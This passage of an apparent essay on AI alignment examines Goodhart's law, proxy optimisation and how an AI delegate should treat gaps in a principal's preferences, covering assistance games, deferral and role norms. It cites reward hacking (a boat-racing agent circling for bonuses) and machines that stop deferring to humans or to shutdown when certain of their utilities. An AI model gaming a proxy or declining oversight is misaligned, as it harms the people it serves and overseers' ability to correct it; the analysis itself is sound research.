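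He gives the example of an AI with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a certain meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so an AI that averaged the ratings would serve the meal. Averaging might be right if one of the models were true and the AI didn't know which. On the Relative version, there is no fact about which model is true, and a huge disagreement between them is a reason to avoid the meal.

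As Steiner, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, acknowledges, the two versions look alike on easy problems. When OpenAI trained an AI system to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, the boat went round in circles collecting bonuses, crashed repeatedly and never finished. Any reasonable account of what the designers wanted would count that as a failure. On harder problems, the Relative version picks out three kinds of bad behaviour:

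- The AI models people in a way that they would object to, for instance by treating everything they do as what they wanted.
- It settles conflicts between models of a person in a way that the person dislikes.
- It pushes the world into conditions where describing people as having preferences no longer works.

Steiner shows how conflicts can be settled badly with the example of an AI that breaks every apparent tie between human moral intuitions by choosing whatever produces the most paperclips. No single decision has to go against a person's preferences, but the pattern is plainly objectionable. In the director's case, a delegate could fill every gap in her preferences in favour of the consultant without ever choosing a plan she ranks below another. She would object to how it filled the gaps, and that objection would rest on her meta-preferences. An observer has to infer those too, so the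 standard for judging the process partly depends on the process itself. Steiner accepts that his account is self-referential and thinks this is tolerable.

It is also hard to decide which models to include in the comparison. If absurd models like the reversed tea drinker count, almost every outcome will be a success under some models and a failure under others. The comparison could instead be limited to the director's admissible completions. An observer would first have to know her firm preferences, but could then check which proxy failures occur under every completion.

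### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Answering this question requires a model of how a proxy fails. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a human who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. The human's utility function U and the cost function C both increase with every attribute. A state is feasible if C is at most zero and no attribute is below its own lower bound, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The robot then raises the proxy as far as these constraints allow.

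Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound there. Suppose the director's delegate maximises health and ends with some money still in education. Moving a little of that money to health would raise the proxy, which doesn't count education, so the delegate had not yet maximised health. The same argument works as long as any money is left in education.

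The proof uses only the proxy, the costs and the lower bounds, not the principal's utility function. This part of Goodhart's law therefore holds even if the principal has no complete objective, or no objective at all. Her preferences matter only for whether the final state is bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harm with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out of the proxy. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The designers end up worse off than when they started, whichever two of the four attributes are in the proxy.

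Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general result relies on a condition that the philosopher Sven Neth calls Compactness. For every number k, the set of feasible states (C(s) ≤ 0) with utility of at least k (U(s) ≥ k) must be closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world further and further in any direction eventually makes it either infeasible or bad. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every fixed, incomplete proxy can eventually push the human's utility below any chosen level, if the lower bound of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough.

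### Neth's revision

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, keeps the theorem about unmentioned features but argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. He uses an example with two features, x and y. For the director, x can be health and y education. Neither can go below zero, and together they must satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y, where y is education, and the proxy is x. Maximising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), because 2^4.25 + 2^0 is about 20. Starting from (2, 2), this raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds, but the proxy hasn't failed, because education can't fall below zero and so a worse result isn't possible. The theorem on unlimited damage covers cases where the lower bounds are low enough, and the actual bounds may not be.

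Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how low utility can go. If k is set at that limit, every feasible state meets the threshold, and the set of feasible states is unbounded when the lower bounds on features are ignored. Yet a proxy can still fail when utility has such a limit. Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. Compactness no longer holds, but maximising x still leads to the same lopsided corner, and the best state is still about (3.32, 3.32).

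He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best result, by the first theorem, but it might still improve on the current state, as it does from (2, 2).

Actual Balance rules that out. It holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now and the present state is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications. It may gain from publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if the present situation is better than any in which significance has fallen to its minimum, maximising the number of papers will eventually leave the department worse off than it is now.

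The support for Actual Balance is partly empirical. Neth argues that the world is already somewhat well rounded, and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. This is more plausible for a working department than for a neglected one, where even a lopsided improvement might be better than no change. His result also concerns the long run and gives no indication of how soon the harm will begin. (He does note that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton observed a similar rise and fall in 2023, in reinforcement learning with a simplified reward model.)

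### How much of an objective the conditions require

The three conditions need different amounts of structure. Compactness depends on the utility scale, and stretching or squeezing that scale can remove it without changing the order of states. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states are ordered. Neth adds in passing that this order need not be complete.

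This is because Actual Balance only compares the present state with states in which the neglected feature is at its minimum. Suppose the director is sure that the foundation's present mix of spending is better than any feasible plan with nothing for education. She may be unable to rank the health plan against the education plan, or most other pairs, but the argument still holds because it doesn't use those rankings.

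Actual Balance is more useful than Minimal Balance for a principal whose preferences have gaps, even though it requires more from a single utility function. Minimal Balance requires no ordering of the states below the best one, but it presupposes that a best state exists. She may have only a range of states that nothing else beats, with no preference between them.

### The calculation with gaps

Neth's example can be extended to a director who has no exact weight for health against education. The extension and its arithmetic are not in his paper. Let the value of a state be

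wx + (1 − w)y,

where any w from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible. Because the value changes in a straight line as w changes, a state that is better at both 0.3 and 0.7 is better on every weight between them, and she prefers it.

She starts from (3, 3), which is worth 3 under every weighting and uses 16 of the 20 available units of resources. If her delegate maximises health, it first puts the unused resources into health and then cuts education to increase health further.

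| State | Health | Education | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.7 | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| Unused resources spent on health | 3.58 | 3 | 3.18 | 3.41 | Better on every weight |
| Education cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.60 | 3.40 | Depends on the weight |
| Health maximised | 4.25 | 0 | 1.27 | 2.97 | Worse on every weight |
| Equal amounts | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | Better on every weight |
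| Value maximised at w = 0.7 | 3.81 | 2.58 | 2.95 | 3.44 | Depends on the weight |

Maximising health alone is a determinate failure because, on every admissible weight, it leaves the director worse off than if the delegate had done nothing. The delegate could also have reached (3.32, 3.32), which is better than the starting point on every admissible weight.

This verdict depends on the range of weights and on the starting point. The final state is worth 4.25w, which exceeds 3 when w is above about 0.706. If a weight of 0.8 were admissible, the final state would be worth 3.40 at that weight, and it would no longer be determinate that the proxy had failed. From a starting point of (2, 2), the same final state is a gain for weights above about 0.47 and a loss for lower ones. Neth's equal weights make it a small gain, but the director cannot say whether it is a gain or a loss.

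Even when a proxy determinately fails, the size of the loss can be indeterminate. Neth measures the actual loss from a proxy as the value of the starting state minus the value of the final one. In this example, the loss is 1.73 at w = 0.3 and 0.03 at w = 0.7, so a delegate could tell the director that maximising health had made things worse, but not whether the loss was serious or trivial.

The point at which the optimisation becomes harmful is also partly indeterminate. Once the delegate has spent the unused resources, cutting education to pay for health immediately lowers the value on weights of 0.6 or less. On higher weights, some cuts still raise the value, and at w = 0.7 they do so until the delegate reaches (3.81, 2.58). Beyond that, every cut lowers the value on every admissible weight. But the result is worse than the start on every weight only once education has fallen to about 0.1.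 Over most of the route from (3.81, 2.58) to the end, the director can therefore be sure that the delegate is going too far, but can't say that it has left her worse off overall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes. The human would compare how much value a little more of each attribute adds relative to its cost, then choose the next proxy accordingly. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and true utility, and that people usually use a proxy because these are hard to measure. Gaps in the human's objective can also leave the comparison without an answer. At (4, 2), a little more education adds more for its cost than a little more health for every weight below 0.8, so the director has good reason to put education back into the proxy. At (3, 3), the answer depends on whether her weight is above or below 0.5, and her objective doesn't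 settle that.

### When the proxy includes everything

The delegate might measure both health and education so that neither is left out, but it would then need to decide how much weight to give each. Neth mentions a proxy like this, where someone who doesn't know the true weights adds the features together. His model doesn't directly cover this case, because the proxy includes every feature.

Suppose the delegate maximises the completion with w = 0.7, which leads to (3.81, 2.58). If the director's true weight were 0.3, this would be an ordinary proxy failure, because the result would be worth 2.95 to her, compared with 3 for doing nothing and 3.44 for the best feasible state. If her true weight were 0.7, the delegate would have done as well as possible. If she has no true weight, it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that the delegate made things worse than doing nothing.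 The delegate hasn't contradicted any of her preferences, but on weights below about 0.34 the result is worse for her than leaving the money where it was.

Choosing a weight doesn't always lead to this problem. If the delegate maximises any completion with a weight between about 0.32 and 0.68, the result is better than doing nothing under every admissible weight. The comparison becomes indeterminate only when the delegate chooses a weight near either end of the admissible range.

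A reader of Steiner's series argued that assuming a true objective strengthens the warning in Goodhart's law, because if proxies fail even when there is a definite target, they can hardly do better without one. The example supports this argument where the proxy fails on every admissible weight, since the conclusion then doesn't depend on the director having any particular one. It doesn't support the argument at (4, 2) or (3.81, 2.58), where some admissible weights imply that the proxy has left her worse off and others imply that it hasn't. A researcher who assumed a single true weight would report a success or a failure there that the director's preferences don't establish.

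So nostalgebraist was right that a judgement of failure needs a standard, but the standard doesn't have to be a function with one best outcome. A few firm comparisons are enough to call a plan that leaves nothing for education a failure. Manheim's diagnosis fits states such as (4, 2), where different weights give different verdicts because the director hasn't decided how much education she would give up for better health.

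## What can a delegate do where the objective has gaps?

Even if the director's delegate knows exactly which comparisons she has settled, it still has to decide how to spend the ten million dollars. It could act only where her admissible completions agree, hand the choice back to her, follow the norms of its role, or pick any one of the acceptable plans. Each rule works for only some gaps.

### Acting only where completions agree

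The most cautious rule allows a plan only if every admissible completion ranks it at least as high as every alternative. A delegate that follows this rule never settles a question the director has left open. If the only options are the health plan and its trimmed version, the delegate funds the full health plan. Once the education plan is also available, no plan comes first under every completion, so the delegate funds nothing, even though every completion ranks an unspent budget below both full plans.

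A weaker rule avoids this by having the delegate reject an option only if some alternative is better under every completion. This removes the unspent budget and the trimmed plan but leaves the other two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a stricter rule that keeps only options that come first on at least one of the person's utility functions. Suppose the health plan scores 10 on u and 4 on v, the education plan scores 5 and 9, and a compromise plan scores 7 and 6. The weaker rule keeps the compromise because neither of the other plans beats it on both functions. The stricter rule drops it because it comes first on neither. One reason to drop it is that a coin toss between the health and education plans averages 7.5 on u and 6.5 on v, which is higher than the compromise on both.

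Economists have a related rule that needs no utility functions. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe each choice by its menu, X, and an ancillary condition, d, such as the wording of the question, which may affect the choice without changing the options. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available:

x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any menu X containing both options and any condition d,

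where C(X, d) is the set of options she might choose. This relation can have gaps but no cycles. If she unambiguously chose x over y, y over z and z over x, she could choose nothing from a menu of all three, because she would never pick any of them with the other two available.

The relation doesn't rank two options when the circumstances change which one a person chooses. Suppose someone would pay up to $56 for a keyboard after seeing a high number and up to $16 after seeing a low one (the averages for the two extreme groups in the social security number experiment). At any price in between, she buys it after the high number and refuses it after the low one, so the relation doesn't rank the keyboard against the money.

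As a rough calculation for an objective like the director's, suppose that the weight on health ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, as before, and that proposals change health and education in every proportion equally often. The completions then disagree on about 24 per cent of all proposals, and on about 48 per cent of those that raise one and lower the other. Adding criteria makes agreement rarer. If each of n criteria were equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that they all agreed would be 1/2^(n−1), or 1 in 16 for five criteria. Real criteria usually overlap, so they would agree more often, but a delegate that waited for unanimity on every trade-off would still wait often.

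The delegate could get more verdicts by ignoring some of the director's choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this where there is evidence that a person misunderstood her options, but deciding which choices to ignore requires a normative assumption that behaviour alone can't supply. A short record of choices can instead lead the delegate to too many verdicts. If it has seen the director choose between health and education only once, and she chose health, it has never seen her pick education with health available. It may then conclude that she firmly prefers health, even though it hasn't seen her choose under other conditions.

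### Handing the choice back

Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and leave them to people. She doesn't want to limit machines to giving advice, because algorithms already select people's news and decide on their mortgages, and she expects such uses to spread. People are already "in the loop" in several ways, for example when only a person can launch a weapon or when a machine learns from someone what they want. In these arrangements the person authorises or informs the machine, whereas in Chang's proposal the person supplies part of the objective. The director would commit herself to one of the plans rather than report a weight she already had.

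Even someone who rejects Chang's account of parity could accept the proposal, since the director has authority over the foundation's money and her delegate doesn't. Its practical limits are more serious. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would defeat its purpose and endanger people. Similar problems arise in automated trading and some medical and military uses. Handing choices back makes more sense when they are rare and there is time to think. It also works only if the director can reach a view when asked, and the betting experiments suggest that her answer may depend on how the delegate asks.

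When a choice affects many people, it may be unclear whom to ask. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Chang's ideas to a dispute over Amazon's facial recognition system, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union used the system to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs, and reported false matches, a disproportionate share of them for people of colour. Amazon replied that the test used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task. A higher threshold would reduce false matches but miss more true ones. Amazon's engineers, the police and the people the system misidentifies may weigh these errors differently. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want affected communities to have ways to dissent during design, training and deployment. A machine that asks only its developer may be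 asking someone who has no authority to decide for everyone else.

### Following the norms of a role

A human grants officer who can't reach the director would normally look at the foundation's charter, its promises and the usual standards of her profession. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose something similar for AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

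Suppose the foundation has promised its clinics two more years of support. The director may have no preference between the outcomes of the two plans, but the norm of keeping promises favours the health plan. A norm against self-dealing would stop the delegate from filling every gap in a consultant's favour. Outsiders can learn these norms in advance and object to them, which they can't easily do with weights inside a trained model. But a choice based on these norms reflects the standards of the role and may not match what the director would have decided if asked.

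Norms can also conflict. Sharing a donor's liver over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance of receiving it, but the longer journey increases the risk of damage. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies and compared them on measures including total deaths, fairness between regions and transport distance. They identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure, then left the choice between those to policymakers. An allocator with duties both to save lives and to treat regions fairly would face the same choice. Conflicts of this kind show that role norms can't fill every gap. Wang concludes that they block the appeal to role norms, but norms that settled half of the director's open comparisons would still leave her delegate with fewer to resolve.

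A delegate can stop norms from conflicting by giving one of them strict priority and using the others only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues recommend this for instructions to shut a machine down, which are clear and easy to follow. Strict priority works less well for vague or far-reaching norms. A machine that gave strict priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

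### Picking among the options that remain

If the norms don't settle what to do and there is no time to ask, the delegate may have to pick an option arbitrarily. Philosophers disagree about when this is permissible. Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but often unfitting for someone like Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. Chang objects to coin tosses between options on a par, but her objection is based on how the options compare, and she treats outside considerations, such as saving time, separately. So even on her view, a coin toss might be acceptable in an emergency, because delay would be worse than either option.

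Picking carries another danger when the delegate makes several choices. Suppose it must fund either health or education in each of two regions, and any weight on health from 0.3 to 0.7 is again admissible.

| Region | If it funds health | If it funds education |
|---|---|---|
| North | 3 units of health | 2 units of education |
| South | 2 units of health | 3 units of education |

The objective doesn't rank the options in either region, since health is better in the north only if its weight is above 0.4, and in the south only if its weight is above 0.6. If the delegate tosses a coin for each region, it has a one in four chance of funding education in the north and health in the south. That produces 2 units of each, while the opposite assignment would produce 3 of each. Both choices were permissible on their own, but together they are worse than the opposite assignment whatever the weight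 on health.

The delegate can avoid this by picking one weight and using it for both regions. Depending on the weight, it will get 5 units of education, 3 units of each, or 5 units of health, and none of these is worse on every weight than another available combination. The weight is as arbitrary as the coin tosses, but it makes the choices consistent with each other, which is a good reason for a delegate facing many related choices to adopt one completion rather than pick afresh each time.

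### Assistance games

So far, the delegate has followed rules for when to ask, but in an assistance game, asking can follow from its goal instead. A human and a machine share one utility function, which only the human knows. The machine tries to maximise this function while learning about it from what the human does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used such a game in 2017 to study when a machine would let a human switch it off. The machine can carry out a new plan immediately, do nothing, or defer by letting the human approve or stop the plan.

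Suppose the director has a complete objective. Her delegate thinks a new plan is equally likely to be 4 points better than the present arrangement or 2 points worse. Acting at once gains 1 point on average, and doing nothing gains 0. If the delegate defers, she approves the plan in the good case and stops it in the bad one, for an average gain of 2. More generally,

E[max(ν(x), ν(o))] ≥ max(E[ν(x)], E[ν(o)]),

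where x is the new plan, o is the present arrangement, ν is her utility function and E is the average over what the delegate considers possible. If the director never makes mistakes, deferring is therefore at least as good as the alternatives.

If she answers wrongly with probability e, the average gain from deferring falls to 2 − 3e, so deferring beats acting only if e is below one third. If the delegate were instead certain that the plan would gain 1 point, deferring would gain only 1 − e on average, so it would never ask a director who sometimes erred. Benavoli and colleagues proved general versions of these results and tested them in 1,000 simulated games, in each of which a machine learned from 30 error-prone choices. Machines that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility function never deferred, while machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. When asking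 itself reduces the gain, a machine that is certain of the human's utilities has no reason to ask even a human who never errs.

All of this assumes that the human knows her objective. Lawrence Chan and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly between options whose average rewards she doesn't know. In their version, the machine sees which option the human chooses and may select a different one, but only the human observes the reward. They found that people who would do better alone aren't necessarily easier to help. Someone who would do worse alone can be easier to help if her choices reveal more of what she has learned. For example, if she repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one, the machine can infer the results it didn't see.

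This model fits Plott's idea of a person who hasn't yet discovered what she wants, because each option has a fixed average reward and so a complete ranking exists to be found. If the director's objective has a gap, her delegate has no such reward to infer.

### When the human has several unranked objectives

Benavoli and colleagues consider a human with two utility functions who is forced to choose even when they disagree. They suppose that each time she must answer, she combines the functions with a slightly different weight. Let ν′ be the combination with her average weight, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between x and y on the two functions, and let τ be the spread of her weights. The probability that she chooses x over y is then approximately

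Φ((ν′(x) − ν′(y)) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the director's weight on u averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. She chooses the health plan over the education plan whenever the weight is above one half, which happens about 84 per cent of the time. She always chooses the full health plan over the trimmed one, because it is better on both functions. The formula looks like a standard model of someone with one utility function who makes random errors, except that the size of the errors depends on the pair of plans compared. A delegate that assumed a single function would wrongly treat the 16 per cent of answers favouring education as mistakes.

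If the delegate also believed it knew that function exactly, it would never defer to her. Asking her to make comparisons she couldn't make would therefore lead it to stop consulting her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current methods of AI alignment, which usually force annotators to choose, are flawed from the start. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it requires a delegate with no uncertainty. A delegate with enough uncertainty could still defer, as in the earlier example with rare errors. The argument also assumes a particular account of how people answer when forced to choose, though they cite other accounts that lead to similar behaviour.

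Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people decline to choose between options. In a simulation, a person with two hidden utility functions made 100 choices and could keep more than one option each time. A model that looked for two functions recovered both closely enough to account for the choices. Real answers would be harder to interpret. They note that someone with only one utility function may also decline because the options are too similar for her to tell apart. The delegate would need follow-up questions to distinguish this from a real conflict between objectives.

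Benavoli and colleagues then redesign the assistance game so that each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single number. If the delegate defers, the human approves the new plan only if it is better than the present arrangement by her own incomplete ranking, and otherwise keeps what she has. They state that if she is rational, no other action beats deferring, and they regard this as essentially the same result as for a single utility function.

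A gap in the objective gives the delegate much less reason to ask. Suppose the education plan is already in place and scores 5 on utility function u and 9 on v, while the new health plan scores 10 and 4. If the delegate defers, the director keeps the education plan. If it funds the health plan without asking, the outcome is neither better nor worse, because the health plan scores higher on u but lower on v. With only one utility function, deferring would have been at least as good as acting without asking.

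The guarantee can also fail when the delegate is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues say that their results hold specifically where one action is strictly better than another. An example that is not in their paper shows why trade-offs cause trouble. Suppose the present arrangement scores 5 on both functions, while the new plan scores 10 on one and 4 on the other, with either order equally likely. The delegate can't tell which function would get the 10, but the director will see the details before deciding.

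| Delegate's action | Average on u | Average on v |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 7 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Defer | 5 | 5 |

The director doesn't rank either version of the plan above the present arrangement, so she stops whichever one she sees. But carrying out the plan without asking is better on average than deferring, on both functions. This is a version of Lederman's puzzle, since she prefers the gamble to the present arrangement without preferring either of its outcomes. Deferring is sure to be at least as good on both functions only if she would rank the plan against the present arrangement in every case the delegate considers possible.

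The delegate could ask the principal to approve the gamble before either of them knew the details, but then she would lose the chance to reject the version she got. She may care more about that veto than about the higher averages. Her preferences between outcomes don't settle this, so she and the delegate would need to agree on when it should ask her, as well as what to ask.

### Can a delegate find the gaps?

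Wang argues that current AI agents have an Identification Problem: they can't identify gaps at all, because they are designed as optimisers. Many agents add up several objectives with fixed weights, and the total, like any single utility function, leaves no gaps. Self-driving cars commonly plan their routes this way, combining safety, comfort and progress into a single score with weights that engineers adjust in tests.

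Other systems list the options that no alternative beats on every objective, but these lists don't show where the gaps are. For someone who likes both apples and oranges, three apples and four oranges would appear on the list alongside one apple and seven oranges. She might prefer one bundle, be indifferent between them or have no ranking. Measuring how evenly a model splits its probabilities between options doesn't help either, because an even split may reflect uncertainty or a tie rather than a gap.

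Language models can describe a choice as hard, but Wang thinks they are only acting as if they were making it. That matters less for a delegate than for an agent with aims of its own, because a delegate needs to recognise when the director has no ranking, and it could do so without finding the choice hard itself. Wang doubts that training data could teach this on a large scale, because records of behaviour rarely distinguish gaps from ties, and few people could label the difference reliably. But the director could take the small-improvement test without knowing that distinction. The test takes more questions, and her answers may still vary with the wording, so it is more practical for one principal than for a large population of annotators.

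Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. If they all favour the same option, the agent prefers it, and if they disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. This implements the unanimity rule, and in principle it solves the Identification Problem, but Wang offers it as a concept and hasn't tested it. Someone must also choose how widely the weights vary. If the range is too narrow, the delegate will miss real gaps, and if it is too wide, the delegate will ask about comparisons the director has already settled. Asking, role norms and picking can't solve the Identification Problem by themselves, because a delegate must know where the gaps are before it can use these methods to fill them.

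### Must the delegate resolve the choice?

Even a delegate that identifies a gap faces what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. For Wang, a person resolves a hard choice by forming a preference through deliberation, and this changes the person. Sartre's student, for example, might decide to fight and become someone to whom fighting matters most. Wang argues that no current AI agent can revise its objectives in a comparable way, and that giving agents this ability could be dangerous because their new objectives might conflict with human ones.

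This is a limitation for an agent that is supposed to have values of its own, but it is less serious for a delegate. If the director's delegate deliberated until it preferred education, the director would still have no preference, and the delegate would have filled the gap in her objective with part of its own. Only she can resolve the choice in Wang's sense, so the delegate has a strong reason to hand it back to her when there is time.

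Wang's case for letting AI agents resolve choices is strongest when asking is impractical and picking seems inappropriate. Random picking also weakens the connection between an agent's internal state and its action, which may make it harder to hold the agent accountable. But if the director authorised a coin toss in advance, people could hold her accountable for that decision and the delegate accountable for using the coin only as she had allowed.

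In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes a broader objection to methods that keep several objectives separate. The agent must eventually choose among the options that no other option beats, and it can do so in one of three ways. Spizzirri argues that an implicit weighting brings back the common scale the method was supposed to avoid, an arbitrary pick gives up the claim to be aligned with human values, and asking a human every time is impractical on a large scale.

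The rules in this section do lead to these outcomes, with inaction as another possibility.

| Rule | How the delegate reaches a final choice | What remains of Spizzirri's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on agreement | It acts on a unanimous verdict or leaves things as they are | Inaction may itself be determinately worse |
| Hand the choice back | The principal decides | She can't decide everything in time |
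| Follow role norms | It uses priorities that other people have set | Those priorities are a weighting, and they may conflict |
| Pick | It uses a coin or an arbitrary weight | The principal's preferences don't support that pick over another |

Spizzirri is right that keeping objectives separate only postpones the final choice, but making that choice arbitrarily need not abandon alignment. A delegate that picks between the full health and education plans still respects the director's firm preference for either plan over an unspent budget, so it adds to her objective without contradicting it. A delegate can also use a weight of 0.5 for one budget without claiming that 0.5 is the correct rate of exchange between health and education. The objection to arbitrary choices is stronger when training hides the weight inside a model, because nobody can then see or challenge what the model has added.

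Spizzirri also criticises assistance games for allowing uncertainty about *which* utility function a person has but not about *whether* she has one. The version with several utilities partly answers this by letting her leave options unranked. But it still assumes she has a definite list of utility functions for the machine to learn, so it doesn't cover a director who forms new preferences as the machine questions her.

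The director could try to reduce the arbitrariness by deciding in advance how her delegate should fill gaps. For instance, she might want it to ask her about any grant above a million dollars, toss a coin for smaller ones and never break a tie in favour of a consultant. Spizzirri replies that such meta-preferences are themselves values, so they can conflict too, and she would need further meta-preferences to resolve those conflicts. So she can't justify every part of her procedure by appealing to a higher-level preference. She can still adopt a procedure without that justification, and her delegate would then have her authority to make a choice that her preferences between the plans don't determine.

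## Can goals be worked out jointly without the delegate deciding them?

A director who can't say which plan she prefers might find out by starting work. She and her delegate could fund a few clinics and schools, look at the results and then decide what to aim for next. This could fill gaps in her preferences that the delegate can only work around by asking her or picking a plan. But it would give the delegate some say over the standard she later uses to judge its work.

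### Aims that become specific in use

According to Kanwal and Tran's summary, the American philosopher John Dewey thought that goals emerge during action as provisional "ends-in-view", which people adjust as they see the results. Henry Richardson gave a more exact account in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). He argued that people can reason about final ends, the things they want for their own sake, by specifying them, which means adding clauses about who, what, where, when or how. Whatever achieves the more specific end must also count as achieving the original, and the more specific end should fit better with the person's other ends.

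Suppose the director wants the children of one district to have a decent education. She learns from a year of small grants that many of them miss lessons because they are ill. She decides she wants every child there to be well enough to attend school and able to read by the age of ten. This counts as a decent education in her original sense, so she has given up nothing. She can now rank a clinic beside the school above a larger one in the next town, although she never decided in general how to trade health against education. But she could have made the aim specific in other ways, such as wanting more pupils to finish secondary school, and several versions might fit her other ends equally well.

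Three things can happen to an aim while it is being worked out. In the earlier examples, the director's preferences were consistent with any weight on health from 0.3 to 0.7.

- Refining: no weight in that range was hers before, and she narrows it to between 0.4 and 0.5.
- Discovering: her weight was 0.45 all along, and she finds this out.
- Replacing: she moves to a weight of 0.8. She now prefers the budget that leaves nothing for education, which every weight in her original range ranked below doing nothing.

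Refining a principal's goals and discovering goals she already had leave the same record, since in both cases the range of possible goals narrows and she keeps every firm preference. Replacing her goals reverses at least one firm preference, so a delegate that knew those preferences beforehand could detect it.

### Criteria that change with the results

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners decide what counts as good output from a language model. The model had to pick up to three well-known names out of each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria they could edit. They marked some of the model's answers good or bad, and the tool searched for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

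Participants needed criteria to mark the answers, but marking also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of them also admitted to marking some answers as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

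When people add a criterion, they may be refining their goal or discovering part of it. Changing "all" to "most" looks more like replacing the goal, because some answers that had failed would now pass. The change also brought the standard closer to what the model could already do. But the strict rule may have been only a rough proxy for a useful answer, and the participants may have learned that it was too strict. We can't tell from their marks alone which reading is right.

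From these sessions, Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine such criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine volunteers and, for nearly all of them, one task. The researchers doubt that another hour or two would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting their standards to the particular outputs in front of them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) treats the same observation as a reason for caution and raises the question of how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to whichever outputs people happen to see. In that study, some of the participants' earlier concerns faded while they reviewed outputs, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention.

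Some changes people made to their criteria in later studies are easier to defend. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), people used an AI tool to score collections of cases. One participant who already had a criterion for blood loss added one for age after noticing that the same loss is more dangerous for a child. That reason also applies to patients the participant had not yet seen. *iRULER* (2026) reports that people found logical flaws in their own marking schemes once they applied them to real writing. Removing a contradiction improves a scheme whatever its author wants from it. To separate such corrections from reactions to a particular sample, researchers could show different samples to different people and see whether their criteria converge.

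### Assistants that help people say what they want

Developers have begun to train AI assistants for this kind of work. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, treat a good question as one whose answer improves the final result. If h is the conversation so far, a is a question, o is the answer and y is the result, the value of asking is

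V(a | h) = E[max over y of E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max over y of E[U(y) | h],

where U is the user's utility function. This is the expected value of the best result the assistant could produce after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best it could produce without asking.

The training used detailed descriptions of photographs, with up to 15 details hidden from each. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked, and the assistant was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. When the simulated user answered one question per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78.2 per cent of the details, compared with 27.7 per cent for the untrained model. Without any questions, both recovered about 14 per cent, so the improvement came from the assistant's questions rather than from better guessing.

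In the preregistered study that followed, 76 people each described six photographs for an assistant to recreate. They could answer up to 15 questions per image and stop at any point. Pranav M R and colleagues report that the trained assistant produced closer matches with fewer questions and in less time. Each question may still take more effort, because in the simulations the trained assistant's questions were 22 to 37 words longer and the answers 7 to 10 words longer. Trained assistants also recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less when they could decide when to stop asking questions.

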